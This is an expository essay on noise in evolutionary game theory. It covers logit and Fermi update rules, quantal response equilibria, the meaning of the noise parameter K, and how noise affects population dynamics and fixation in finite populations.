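We can also derive the logit formula from a player who has to pay for accuracy. Let p(s) be the probability that she chooses strategy s. The entropy of her choice, H, is minus the sum of p(s) ln p(s) over all strategies. It is zero if she always picks the same strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, if she picks among n strategies with equal probability. Suppose she chooses the probabilities to maximise

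(sum of p(s)u(s) over all strategies) + K × H.

At the maximum, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one strategy to another. The marginal value of probability, u(s) − K[ln p(s) + 1], must therefore be the same number m for every strategy. Rearranging gives p(s) = exp[u(s)/K] × exp(−1 − m/K). The last factor is the same for all strategies, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so it equals 1/A. The result is again the logit formula. (It is a maximum rather than a minimum because entropy is a concave function.)

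The entropy term can be interpreted as effort saved by choosing less selectively. Suppose that choosing at random takes no effort, and that a more selective choice takes K(ln n − H) in effort or information. Maximising payoff minus this amount gives the same probabilities as maximising payoff plus KH, since K ln n is a constant. At K = 1, the shoveller on the lattice, who gets 4 if she carries on and 0 if she stops, would need 0.693 in effort to be certain of never stopping. If she stops with probability 0.018 instead, she loses 0.072 in payoff but saves 0.090 in effort, so she is better off making occasional errors.

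This is closer to bounded rationality, because it includes a limit on information or computing power. But the derivation is partly circular, because the player needs to know u(s) to work out the best probabilities, and u(s) is what she was supposed to find hard to learn. It makes more sense as a description of how people behave, taking less care when less is at stake, than of how they think.

Physicists call K a temperature because the same calculation, with energy in place of payoff, gives the Boltzmann distribution of a system in contact with a heat bath. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2016) recounts Blume's proof that some update rules lead a population to such a distribution in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching. The result concerns the population's long-run behaviour and doesn't explain why an individual's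 choices are noisy.

### Players who foresee one another's noise

A player who follows the logit rule responds to what the others are doing now. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium in which each player responds noisily to her expected payoffs, and calculates those payoffs from the other players' actual choice probabilities, including their noise. With logit responses, these quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

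The Stag Hunt example shows how much this foresight can matter. At K = 1, a hunter who is certain that her partner will hunt stag compares a payoff of 5 with one of 3 and hunts stag with probability 0.88. But her partner is just as noisy. If he also hunts stag with probability 0.88, her advantage from stag falls from 2 to 1.28, and she hunts it with probability 0.78. He can work this out too, which lowers his probability to 0.67. Further rounds of the same reasoning lower the probability to 0.50, then 0.27, until both players settle at 0.02. At K = 0.4, the probability settles almost at once, at 0.993. Raising K from 0.4 to 1 therefore eliminates the equilibrium in which both players almost always hunt stag.

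The effect can also go the other way. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also gets a bonus taken from the other player. The Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey note that for some payoffs the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the maximum claim.

Quantal response equilibrium requires far more of players than an update rule does, since they must know everyone's payoffs and how noisy everyone is. They may even be perfectly rational. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) explain in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that it is the ordinary equilibrium of a game with incomplete information if each player's hidden payoffs are private and independent of the other players', and everything else is common knowledge. In *Heterogeneous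 quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer instead model players who differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs and who, in one version, systematically underestimate how strongly others respond.

A large, well-mixed population of logit players in a stag hunt can reach a quantal response equilibrium without foresight. The share of stag hunters stops changing when it equals the probability that a logit player facing that share would choose stag, which is also the equilibrium condition. So if we see only where a population has settled, we can't tell whether people anticipated one another's errors or just kept reacting to them.

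### Can a free parameter explain anything?

A modeller who chooses K after seeing the data can fit a wide range of behaviour. If 20 per cent of burglars stay silent, K = 0.72 fits exactly, and if 40 per cent do, K = 2.47 fits. The data would contradict the logit formula only if more than half stayed silent, because the formula always gives the strategy with the lower payoff a probability below one half.

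Haile and colleagues prove that if the modeller can also choose the distribution of the hidden amounts, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game, as long as players use every strategy at least occasionally. This holds even if the hidden amounts must average zero and be independent across strategies, or if they must have the same distribution for every strategy but may be correlated. We can apply a simple construction from Goeree and colleagues to the burglars. If silence has a hidden amount of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, burglars choose silence 90 per cent of the time, even though it pays one less than confession.

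Most applied work assumes hidden amounts that are independent and identically distributed, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Haile and colleagues accept that this assumption can be very restrictive in games with three or more strategies, but they warn that it may rule out little in a symmetric game with two. This is a serious limitation here because so many evolutionary models have only cooperation and defection.

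The assumption is also questionable. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and people have strong feelings for or against the first option only. If these feelings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, about 42 per cent of people choose the first option and almost nobody chooses the second, which pays more. Goeree and colleagues discuss examples of this kind and know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

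They respond to the theorem by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Every strategy must have some chance of use, the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, a strategy must become more likely when its own payoff rises, and better-paid strategies must be more likely than worse-paid ones. These conditions can exclude most outcomes even without a formula for the curve. In one game, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Row wins 9 at Up–Left, wins 1 at Down–Right and loses 1 otherwise. Column loses 1 at Up–Left and Down–Right and wins 1 otherwise. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy the conditions. The conditions also imply that Row will play Up more often if the prize of 9 increases. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, but laboratory experiments support the predicted increase. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with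 Symmetry* narrows the predictions further by adding conditions that treat players or actions alike.

Haile and colleagues recommend keeping the noise fixed while changing the game. If K = 0.72 fits the burglars when confession gains one year, then with the same K only 6 per cent should stay silent when it gains two, a prediction that could easily fail. They report mixed results. A single noise distribution accounted for the effects of changing payoffs in one study of the traveller's dilemma, but other researchers had to change the noise from game to game or as players gained experience.

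Giving everyone the same K is another simplification. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* instead treats β = 1/K as an individual trait, "payoff sensitivity", that can evolve. Many evolutionary modellers don't fit K at all, because they vary it only to see how the population responds. They still need to know whether a given K means a little noise or a lot.

### K is measured in units of payoff

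Under the Fermi rule, only the ratio of payoff to K matters. The shoveller, who earns 4 while each neighbour earns 3, can therefore seem careful or careless at the same K, depending on how the modeller counts payoffs.

| How the modeller counts payoffs | Shoveller's lead | K | Probability that she copies a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added over four neighbours | 1 | 0.4 | 0.076 |
| Added, with every payoff doubled | 2 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
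| Added, with every payoff doubled | 2 | 0.8 | 0.076 |
| Averaged over four neighbours | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Averaged over four neighbours | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.076 |

When every player has the same number of neighbours, z, dividing K by z converts results for summed payoffs into results for averaged payoffs.

Population size can have the same effect. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, in which each of 20 players plays everyone else and adds up the payoffs. A defector then earns 21 more than a cooperator. At K = 100, which seems to imply almost random copying, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.45. In a population of 200, the defector would earn 201 more and the probability would be only 0.12, so players would appear much more careful just because they had played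 more games.

If players have different numbers of neighbours, no change in K can make comparing total payoffs equivalent to comparing average payoffs. For example, in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, a cooperator with 20 neighbours, ten of them cooperators, earns 10 in total and 0.5 on average. A defector with four neighbours, three of them cooperators, earns 3.6 in total and 0.9 on average. At K = 0.4, the defector is almost certain to copy the cooperator if players compare totals, but does so with probability 0.27 if they compare averages. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, find that the choice between totals and averages can decide whether networks with unequal numbers of neighbours favour cooperation.

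What K stands for determines whether dependence on payoff size is a flaw. If a burglar would give up a fixed amount of freedom to avoid informing, or if the effort of careful thought offsets a fixed amount of payoff, higher stakes should make choices more consistent. Doubling the payoffs then does not change K, and the formula makes a testable prediction. But errors of judgement may grow with the amounts involved. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable when the payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

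For such cases they suggest an older rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to its payoff raised to a power. The payoff-weighted copying rule of Nowak and colleagues has the same form. Doubling all payoffs does not change the probabilities, but adding a constant does. With a power of 2.5, a player chooses an option worth 3 over one worth 4 with probability 0.33. Adding 10 to both payoffs raises that probability to 0.45. The modeller therefore has to justify the zero point of the payoff scale rather than its unit.

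### Do the derivations apply to the Fermi rule?

Mathematically, both derivations still work if keeping one's strategy is treated as an option worth u and copying the other player as an option worth u′. Adding independent Gumbel noise to both values, or maximising expected payoff plus K times entropy, then gives the Fermi formula.

The difficulty is that u′ is the neighbour's payoff, not what the player would earn by copying the neighbour. The defector on the lattice earned 1.2 and her cooperating neighbour earned 3, so at K = 0.4 she copies the neighbour with probability 0.99. These odds would be optimal if copying gave her 3, for an expected payoff of 2.98, but cooperation would give her only 1, so her expected payoff is about 1.00. Hidden tastes don't make her choice rational, because a rational player with unusual tastes would still start from what she herself would earn. In a large,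 well-mixed population the two payoffs coincide, so the Fermi rule can describe a rational player who happens to consider only one alternative.

The Fermi rule can also arise without any decision. Maciejewski and colleagues show that it results when each individual's fitness is exp(π/K), where π is the payoff, and two individuals compete for a place with chances proportional to fitness. K then measures how weakly the game affects reproduction and does not represent error.

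The noise parameter can also stand for fluctuating payoffs, an explanation that suits imitation well. Suppose a player always copies someone whose payoff is higher, but luck adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to each payoff. If she normally earns 4 and the other player normally earns 3, she copies him with probability 1/8, just as she would under the Fermi rule with K = 0.51. But if the usual gap is 2, she never copies him, whereas the Fermi rule with the same K gives a probability of 0.02.

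According to Szabó and Fáth, Matjaž Perc added random amounts of this kind to the payoffs in a 2006 model with very low K. As the fluctuations grew, cooperation first rose and then fell, much as it does in similar models when K increases. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (2007), Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco let the number of games vary randomly from player to player, so two players with the same strategy could earn different amounts. This also weakened selection, and they could reproduce the average effect by raising the temperature. The year before, they had suggested that such an approximation should work best when payoffs vary little among players with the same strategy.

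Fluctuations can also change which strategy has the higher payoff. *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defectors have only a small advantage. Moderate fluctuations sometimes reverse the order of T and R, or of P and S, so that cooperation temporarily earns more. Larger ones can also put P above R, which removes the benefit of mutual cooperation.

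Shocks that hit everyone at once don't average out across the population, so *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) separates them from independent errors of observation. These shocks matter most when gains multiply over time. A strategy that multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones has an average factor of 1, but shrinks by a quarter over one good year and one bad year. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) finds that fluctuations in this setting can make a Hawk–Dove game, which has the same order of payoffs as Snowdrift, behave like a Prisoner's Dilemma. A higher K could not have this effect, because it weakens players' response to payoffs without changing which strategy has the higher payoff.

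## Does individual noise matter in a very large, well-mixed population?

Individual noise affects even a very large population because it changes the average rate at which players switch from each strategy to the other. It also makes the share of cooperators fluctuate at random, but these fluctuations fade as the population grows, and among a million players individual mistakes largely cancel out. How much the change in switching rates matters depends on the update rule, and to see why, we have to derive the population equation from the rule.

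### From individual switches to a population equation

Szabó and Fáth start from the transition rates in their catalogue. Suppose n of N players cooperate. Each defector switches to cooperation at rate w(D→C) and each cooperator to defection at rate w(C→D), where both rates may depend on n. The number of cooperators then rises by one at rate G(n) = (N − n)w(D→C) and falls by one at rate L(n) = n w(C→D).

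Because the switches are random, we can't say what n will be later, only how probable each value is. The probability P(n) changes according to the master equation,

dP(n)/dt = G(n − 1)P(n − 1) + L(n + 1)P(n + 1) − [G(n) + L(n)]P(n).

The first two terms are the ways to arrive at n, from one cooperator fewer or one more, and the last term covers the ways to leave it. Multiplying by n and adding up over all values of n gives the change in the average number of cooperators,

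d⟨n⟩/dt = ⟨G(n)⟩ − ⟨L(n)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over P(n).

This is still exact, but it is no use on its own, because we need the whole of P(n) to work out the average rates. Szabó and Fáth therefore replace the average of each rate with the rate at the average n. Writing x for the average share of cooperators, we get the mean-value equation,

dx/dt = (1 − x)w(D→C) − x w(C→D).

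The approximation works only if P(n) is narrow. Suppose a population is equally likely to consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. In either case, nobody has anyone different to copy, but the approximation would predict plenty of copying between the two groups because the average share of cooperators is one half.

This problem is negligible in large populations, at least for a while. Under imitation rules, the rates G and L contain the product of the shares of cooperators and defectors. If the share of cooperators among 100 players varies around one half like the share of heads in 100 coin tosses, its standard deviation is 0.05, and the approximation overstates the average of this product by 1 per cent. With 10,000 players, the error is 0.01 per cent.

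Traulsen and Hauert reach the same equation by expanding the master equation in powers of 1/N. Their version also has a random term proportional to 1/√N, so a population 100 times as large fluctuates a tenth as much. They illustrate this by simulating a game in which one strategy always does better and 20 per cent of players use it at the start. The players follow the Fermi rule with K = 1, so at first they make the wrong choice in about one comparison in seven. Repeated runs soon spread out widely when there are 100 players, but the spread is barely visible when there are 10,000 equally error-prone players.

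The random fluctuations have disappeared from the mean-value equation, but K has not, because it is still part of the switching rates.

### Copying errors change only the speed

Under proportional imitation, a revising defector looks at a cooperator with probability x and copies with a probability proportional to the gain, if there is one. Let Δ = u(C) − u(D) be the cooperators' payoff advantage. Then w(D→C) = x max(Δ, 0)/(ω − α) and w(C→D) = (1 − x) max(−Δ, 0)/(ω − α), where ω − α is the range of payoffs. Putting these into the mean-value equation gives

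dx/dt = x(1 − x)[max(Δ, 0) − max(−Δ, 0)]/(ω − α) = x(1 − x)Δ/(ω − α).

This is exactly the replicator equation, apart from the constant ω − α, which only sets the unit of time.

Players who make mistakes can produce the same equation as players who don't. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, compare several copying rules, including the straight-line version of the Fermi curve. In the burglars' game, payoffs run from 0 to 3, and the payoff for silence is always 1 lower than for confession. Under proportional imitation, a silent burglar who looks at a confessor copies him with probability 1/3, and a confessor never copies a silent burglar. Under the straight-line rule, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The difference is 1/3 under both rules, so silence disappears at the same speed, even though confessors under the second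 rule mistakenly switch to silence in a third of their comparisons with silent burglars.

With the Fermi rule, a revising defector looks at a cooperator with probability x and copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), while a revising cooperator looks at a defector with probability 1 − x and copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/K)). The population equation is therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)) − 1/(1 + exp(Δ/K))] = x(1 − x) tanh[(u(C) − u(D))/2K].

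We get the last expression by multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(Δ/2K) and those of the second by exp(−Δ/2K), which gives both fractions the same denominator. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, use this equation as a benchmark for lattices, where cooperators can survive. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) also gives the tanh form.

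Since tanh has the same sign as its argument, x rises and falls exactly when it would under the replicator equation. The rest points and their stability are therefore the same at every finite K above 0. In the Snowdrift example, the population still settles at one half, and in the Stag Hunt the dividing line is still at two thirds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Δ is always negative, so cooperators die out however noisy the copying is.

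This may seem surprising when K is so large that players are almost tossing coins. At K = 10, a confessor who looks at a silent burglar copies him with probability 0.475. But a silent burglar who looks at a confessor copies him with probability 0.525, and in a well-mixed population the two kinds of comparison are equally common. Out of 1,000 comparisons of each kind, 475 burglars fall silent and 525 start confessing, for a net loss of 50 silent burglars. The loss is small but systematic, so in a large population it eventually eliminates them. (In a small population, random drift could let silence take over first.)

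When K is much larger than the payoff difference, tanh(Δ/2K) is close to Δ/2K, and we get the replicator equation slowed by a factor of 2K. When K is close to 0, tanh(Δ/2K) is close to −1 or 1, so a strategy with a small payoff advantage spreads as fast as one with a large advantage.

The result also holds for games with more than two strategies. A strategy's growth rate is the population average of tanh(Δ/2K), where Δ is its payoff advantage over another player's strategy, so a better-paid strategy always grows proportionally faster than a worse-paid one. Szabó and Fáth note that any population equation with this property preserves the replicator equation's links with Nash equilibria, including the rule that stable rest points are Nash equilibria. Individual players regularly switch to worse-paid strategies, but these errors do not lead the population to favour those strategies.

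A change in speed alone can still matter in practice. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with average payoffs, the cooperators' disadvantage is (T − 1)x. When x is small, the equation is approximately dx/dt = −(T − 1)x²/2K, so 1/x grows at the constant rate (T − 1)/2K. If one unit of time is the time in which each player revises once on average, then with T = 1.2 and K = 0.4, cooperators take 400 units to fall from 1 per cent of the population to 0.5 per cent. Someone who stopped a simulation after 100 units could easily conclude that cooperators survive.

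K also affects the final outcome once players explore. Suppose one revision in a hundred is a random choice between silence and confession, and the rest follow the Fermi rule. Silent burglars then settle at about 0.5 per cent of the population when K = 0.1 and at about 9 per cent when K = 10. Exploration keeps adding silent burglars, and copying errors only slow their removal.

### Errors that do not depend on finding someone to copy

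The assumptions that *Evolutionary game theory* lists for the replicator equation include changes proportional to payoff differences and the absence of mutation. The Fermi rule drops only the proportionality. The logit rule also allows something like mutation, because its errors can introduce a strategy that nobody is using.

With two strategies in a large, well-mixed population, the logit and Fermi formulas coincide, but a logit player doesn't have to meet a cooperator before she can consider cooperating. The factors x and 1 − x therefore drop out of the switching rates, and the mean-value equation becomes

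dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)) − x.

The donation game makes the consequence easy to see. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c. The burglars' game has this form, since staying silent costs a burglar one year of freedom and gives his partner two. The cooperators' disadvantage is c whatever the value of x, so cooperation settles at

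x = 1/(1 + exp(c/K)).

With c = 1, this is 12 per cent for K = 0.5 and 27 per cent for K = 1. The population approaches this level from any starting point, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time. So in this game K affects only the final outcome under the logit rule and only the speed of approach under the Fermi rule.

| K | Fermi rule: time for silent burglars to fall from 90% to 1% | Logit rule: final share of silent burglars |
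|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.005% |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 14.7 | 27% |
| 10 | 136 | 47.5% |

Suppose there are 10,000 burglars, of whom 100 are silent, and each revises once at K = 0.5. Under the Fermi rule, only about 99 of the 9,900 confessors look at a silent burglar, and about 12 of them copy him by mistake, while about 87 silent burglars start confessing. Under the logit rule, all 9,900 confessors consider silence and about 1,180 choose it, while 88 silent burglars start confessing. The rules differ because errors in favour of cooperation become rare under the Fermi rule as cooperators become rare, but continue at the same rate under the logit rule.

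### Is this cooperation more than error?

The formula for the final share of cooperators does not include the benefit b, so players would cooperate just as often if cooperation gave the other player 200, or almost nothing, instead of 2. At K = 0.5, each revising player cooperates with probability 0.12, whatever she did before, so the population has no lasting group of cooperators.

The errors make the population better off, but only because one player's mistake benefits another in this game. With b = 2 and c = 1, each player earns on average 0.12 more than if nobody cooperated, while someone who always defected would earn 0.24 more. The payoffs therefore still favour defection as strongly as before.

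This cooperation counts as an error if K represents mistakes, but not if it represents hidden tastes. Under either interpretation, the cooperation results from the modeller's choice of K, and the dynamic does not make it advantageous.

Experimenters could test this account by raising b while keeping c the same. If people then cooperated more, logit noise with a fixed K could not fully explain it, and concern for the other player would be an obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation.

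A high level of cooperation can also just mean that players gain little by choosing one strategy over the other. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 and average payoffs, the logit rule with K = 0.4 gives 44 per cent cooperation, compared with none under the Fermi rule. At that level, the payoff from defection is only about 0.09 higher than the payoff from cooperation. This difference is less than a quarter of K, so players choose almost at random.

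In games with several equilibria, logit noise can also remove one of them. *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2023) proves that, in large populations, every strict Nash equilibrium has a stable state close to it when noise is low enough. It also proves that when noise is high enough, only one stable state remains, and the population reaches it from any starting point. This state approaches an even mixture of strategies as noise increases further.

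In the Stag Hunt example, the stag equilibrium found at K = 0.4 disappears at K ≈ 0.64. A population can remain at about 88 per cent stag hunters just below that value, but just above it the same population moves to almost all hare hunters. Under the Fermi rule, a population with that starting share moves towards all stag at any finite K, because it starts above the dividing line of two thirds. So even in a very large population, we can't predict the effect of noise without knowing whether players copy one another or examine their own options.

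### How noise can stop a population from cycling

Besides moving or removing stable states, logit noise can make an unstable state stable. Szabó and Fáth give an example based on Rock-Scissors-Paper. The payoff is b = 0.55 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. (This b is not the benefit in the donation game.) If each strategy has a share of one third, all three have the same expected payoff, so this even mixture is a Nash equilibrium.

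In this rock-paper-scissors game, a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, which makes the even mixture unstable under the replicator equation. The population spirals away from it until nearly everyone is using the same strategy at almost any given time, with the dominant strategy changing from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Under best response, the population goes into a regular cycle. Revising players all choose paper until it is common enough that scissors becomes the best response, then they all choose scissors until rock becomes the best response, and so on. Each strategy's share swings between about 16 and 54 per cent, and a full cycle takes about 1.8 units of time.

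Logit players, by contrast, settle at the even mixture if K is large enough. We can find the critical value of K by checking whether a small deviation from that mixture grows or shrinks.

1. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be small deviations of the shares of rock, paper and scissors from one third. They add up to zero. The payoffs then differ from their common value by e₁ = −d₂ + bd₃, e₂ = bd₁ − d₃ and e₃ = −d₁ + bd₂, which also add up to zero.
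2. For small payoff differences, exp(e/K) is close to 1 + e/K, so the logit rule chooses strategy i with probability 1/3 + eᵢ/3K.
3. The mean-value equation for logit players is the probability of choosing a strategy minus its current share, so each deviation changes at the rate eᵢ/3K − dᵢ.
4. Let D = d₁² + d₂² + d₃², the squared distance from the even mixture. It changes at the rate (2/3K)(d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + d₃e₃) − 2D.
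5. From step 1, d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + d₃e₃ = (b − 1)(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁). Because the deviations add up to zero, the last bracket equals −D/2, so the whole sum is (1 − b)D/2.

Putting this into step 4 gives

dD/dt = 2D[(1 − b)/6K − 1].

Deviations shrink when K is greater than (1 − b)/6, which is 0.075 for b = 0.55. Szabó and Fáth report a slightly lower critical value of about 0.07, presumably because they rounded it or estimated it from computed trajectories. At K = 0.07, a small deviation would still grow by about 7 per cent per unit of time. At K = 0.1, the value in their illustration, it shrinks by about 22 per cent.

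The two terms in the square brackets show why noise helps. The first comes from players' response to payoff differences, which pushes the population further from the even mixture. The second comes from the turnover of strategies, which pulls the population back because a player who revises with little regard to payoffs is about equally likely to choose any of the three. A larger K weakens the response to payoffs but not the turnover.

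Noise in copying, by contrast, only slows the movement away from the even mixture. Under the Fermi rule, the same calculation gives dD/dt = (1 − b)D/6K, which is positive at every K but shrinks as K grows. Players who copy at random reproduce the existing shares on average, so random copying does not return the shares to one third.

Random exploration can stabilize the even mixture of strategies, even when players otherwise imitate. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) adds random switching to the replicator equation for a game where a win has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of −ε. The even mixture becomes stable when μ, the rate of switching from each strategy to each of the others, exceeds (ε − 1)/18. If ε is 1.9, this threshold is 0.05.

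Bladon and colleagues find a similar effect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with players who always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat. Enough mutation stabilises a mixture of all three strategies under each of the four copying rules they compare, and the Fermi rule needs the most mutation. Even when the mixture is stable, random fluctuations in populations of around 10,000 can keep producing large swings between cooperation and defection that the mean-value equation leaves out.

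Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, show that stable cycles can arise in three-strategy games under the logit rule, unlike under the replicator equation. Raising the noise can start such cycles as well as stop them. In another version of Rock-Scissors-Paper, Cianfanelli and Como let a tie pay 2, a win 1 and a loss −1, so that everyone playing the same strategy is an equilibrium. With K = 0.2, the population settles close to one of these equilibria. With K = 0.5, it can cycle, and with K = 1 it settles at the even mixture. These results fit the calculation above, which puts the threshold for this game at two thirds.

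In *The madness of people* (2023), the players' choices also change their environment, which changes the payoffs. In one example, a mixture of strategies is stable when the noise level K is just above 0.18, the population cycles when K is between about 0.13 and 0.18, and it appears to end in a tragedy of the commons when K is lower. Responding more accurately to current payoffs therefore leads these players to a worse environment.

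All these results concern errors that players make independently. Shocks that change everyone's payoffs at once can have different effects. In the Rock-Scissors-Paper model of *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, such shocks, however strong, never change whether the even mixture is stable. But when the mixture is unstable, they can create a stable cycle around it.

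## What changes when the population is finite?

The tanh equation describes the average path of a very large population. With only 20 players, a few mistaken switches in a row can change the outcome, so two populations that start out identical can end up in opposite states. Under the Fermi rule, each population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, because from any mixture there is a nonzero chance that the next switches all go the same way until one strategy is gone. The population then stays in whichever of these two absorbing states it has reached.

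Players' errors are part of the reason a strategy can die out in a finite population. Snowdrift players who follow imitate-if-better without error copy whichever strategy is scarce, so neither has to die out.

The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy eventually takes over the whole population, given how many players use it at the start. The fixation time is the average number of revisions until all players use the same strategy. Modellers take this average either over all histories or only over those in which a particular strategy takes over.

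### One cooperator among 19 defectors

In 2006, Traulsen and colleagues derived the fixation probability for the Fermi rule at any level of noise. They used the intensity of selection, β = 1/K, so a small β means high noise. When j of N players cooperate, each cooperator earns π_C and each defector earns π_D.

1. The number of cooperators rises by one when a defector looks at a cooperator and copies him. It falls by one when a cooperator looks at a defector and copies her. The two kinds of comparison are equally common, so the probability of a step down divided by the probability of a step up is the ratio of the two copying probabilities. For the Fermi rule, this is γ(j) = exp[−β(π_C − π_D)].
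2. Let φ(j) be the probability that cooperators take over from j. On average, one revision can't change this probability, so the gain from a possible step up must balance the loss from a possible step down. It follows that φ(j + 1) − φ(j) is γ(j) times φ(j) − φ(j − 1).
3. Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, all these increases add up to 1. The first increase is φ(1), the next is φ(1)γ(1), the next is φ(1)γ(1)γ(2), and so on. Therefore φ(1) = 1/[1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)].
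4. To find φ(k) for a population that starts with k cooperators, we add up the first k increases.

The formula is simplest for their 20-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. In total, a cooperator earns 3(j − 1) + (20 − j) = 2j + 17, and a defector earns 4j + 2(19 − j) = 2j + 38. The gap of 21 is the same for every j, so γ is always exp(21β) and the sum in step 3 is a geometric series:

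φ(1) = (e^(21β) − 1)/(e^(420β) − 1).

| β | K | One cooperator takes over from 19 defectors | One defector takes over from 19 cooperators | Long-run cooperation with very rare exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.19 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.88 | Practically 0 |

At β = 0.01, copying is almost a coin toss, but the number of cooperators is still 1.23 times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. Cooperators need 19 more rises than falls to take over, so this small bias compounds and makes a takeover 14 times less likely than it would be with no bias.

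The last column assumes that a player occasionally tries the other strategy at random, but so rarely that everyone is using the same strategy again before the next attempt. The time the population spends in each uniform state is then proportional to how easily that state's strategy takes over from the other.

Raising K from 100 to 1,000 makes a lone cooperator 11 times as likely to take over, but her chance never exceeds 0.05, the chance any one of 20 players would have if payoffs had no influence. A lone defector's chance falls towards the same value as noise increases. Noise therefore weakens selection against cooperators but never makes selection favour them. Lowering β had the same effect in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, bringing cooperation under the Fermi rule closer to its limit of one half.

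We need to know this neutral level before attributing cooperation in a more complicated model to noise. For example, *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) reports that cheap talk, meaning costless messages between players, sustains cooperation in a well-mixed finite population only when selection is weak. Some of that cooperation may be due to chance, because weak selection gives every strategy in the model a similar share of the population.

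McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, note that selection never favours cooperation in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma. In some populations structured as networks, however, they find a "sweet spot" of selection intensity, with enough noise for a few cooperators to become established and enough selection for them to spread.

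### Stag Hunt and Snowdrift

Traulsen and colleagues used the same four payoffs in a different order for the other two games. In their Stag Hunt, R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, so stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when there are more than 11 of them. The replicator equation predicts a sharp switch at such a threshold, but in a finite population the switch is gradual.

| Stag hunters at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
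|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Each entry is the probability that everyone ends up hunting stag. Noise raises this probability when the stag hunters start below the dividing line and lowers it when they start well above it.

In a Snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, cooperators do better than defectors when there are fewer than nine cooperators and worse when there are more, so selection pushes the population towards a mixture. The replicator equation predicts that this mixture will last forever, but a finite population must eventually consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors.

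At β = 0.05, the probability that cooperators take over is about 15 per cent, whether they start as a quarter or three quarters of the population. At β = 0.1, it is about 2 per cent over an even wider range of starting shares. The starting point hardly matters because the population first moves to the mixture and stays there for a long time before one strategy takes over. Defectors usually win because the mixture is closer to zero cooperators than to 20.

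Less noise preserves cooperation for longer in this Snowdrift game, although these percentages could suggest that it is bad for cooperation. If nine of the 20 players cooperate at the start, the formulas give an average of about 530 revisions before all players use the same strategy at β = 0, 4,500 at β = 0.05 and 83,000 at β = 0.1. The last figure is more than 4,000 revisions per player. Until then, nearly half of the players cooperate most of the time. The fixation probability describes only how this very long period of coexistence is likely to end.

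Traulsen and Hauert report that the time to fixation grows exponentially with both population size and β in games of this kind, so fixation will practically never occur in a large population. They also warn that this time varies greatly between runs, so the average is a poor forecast for any single population.

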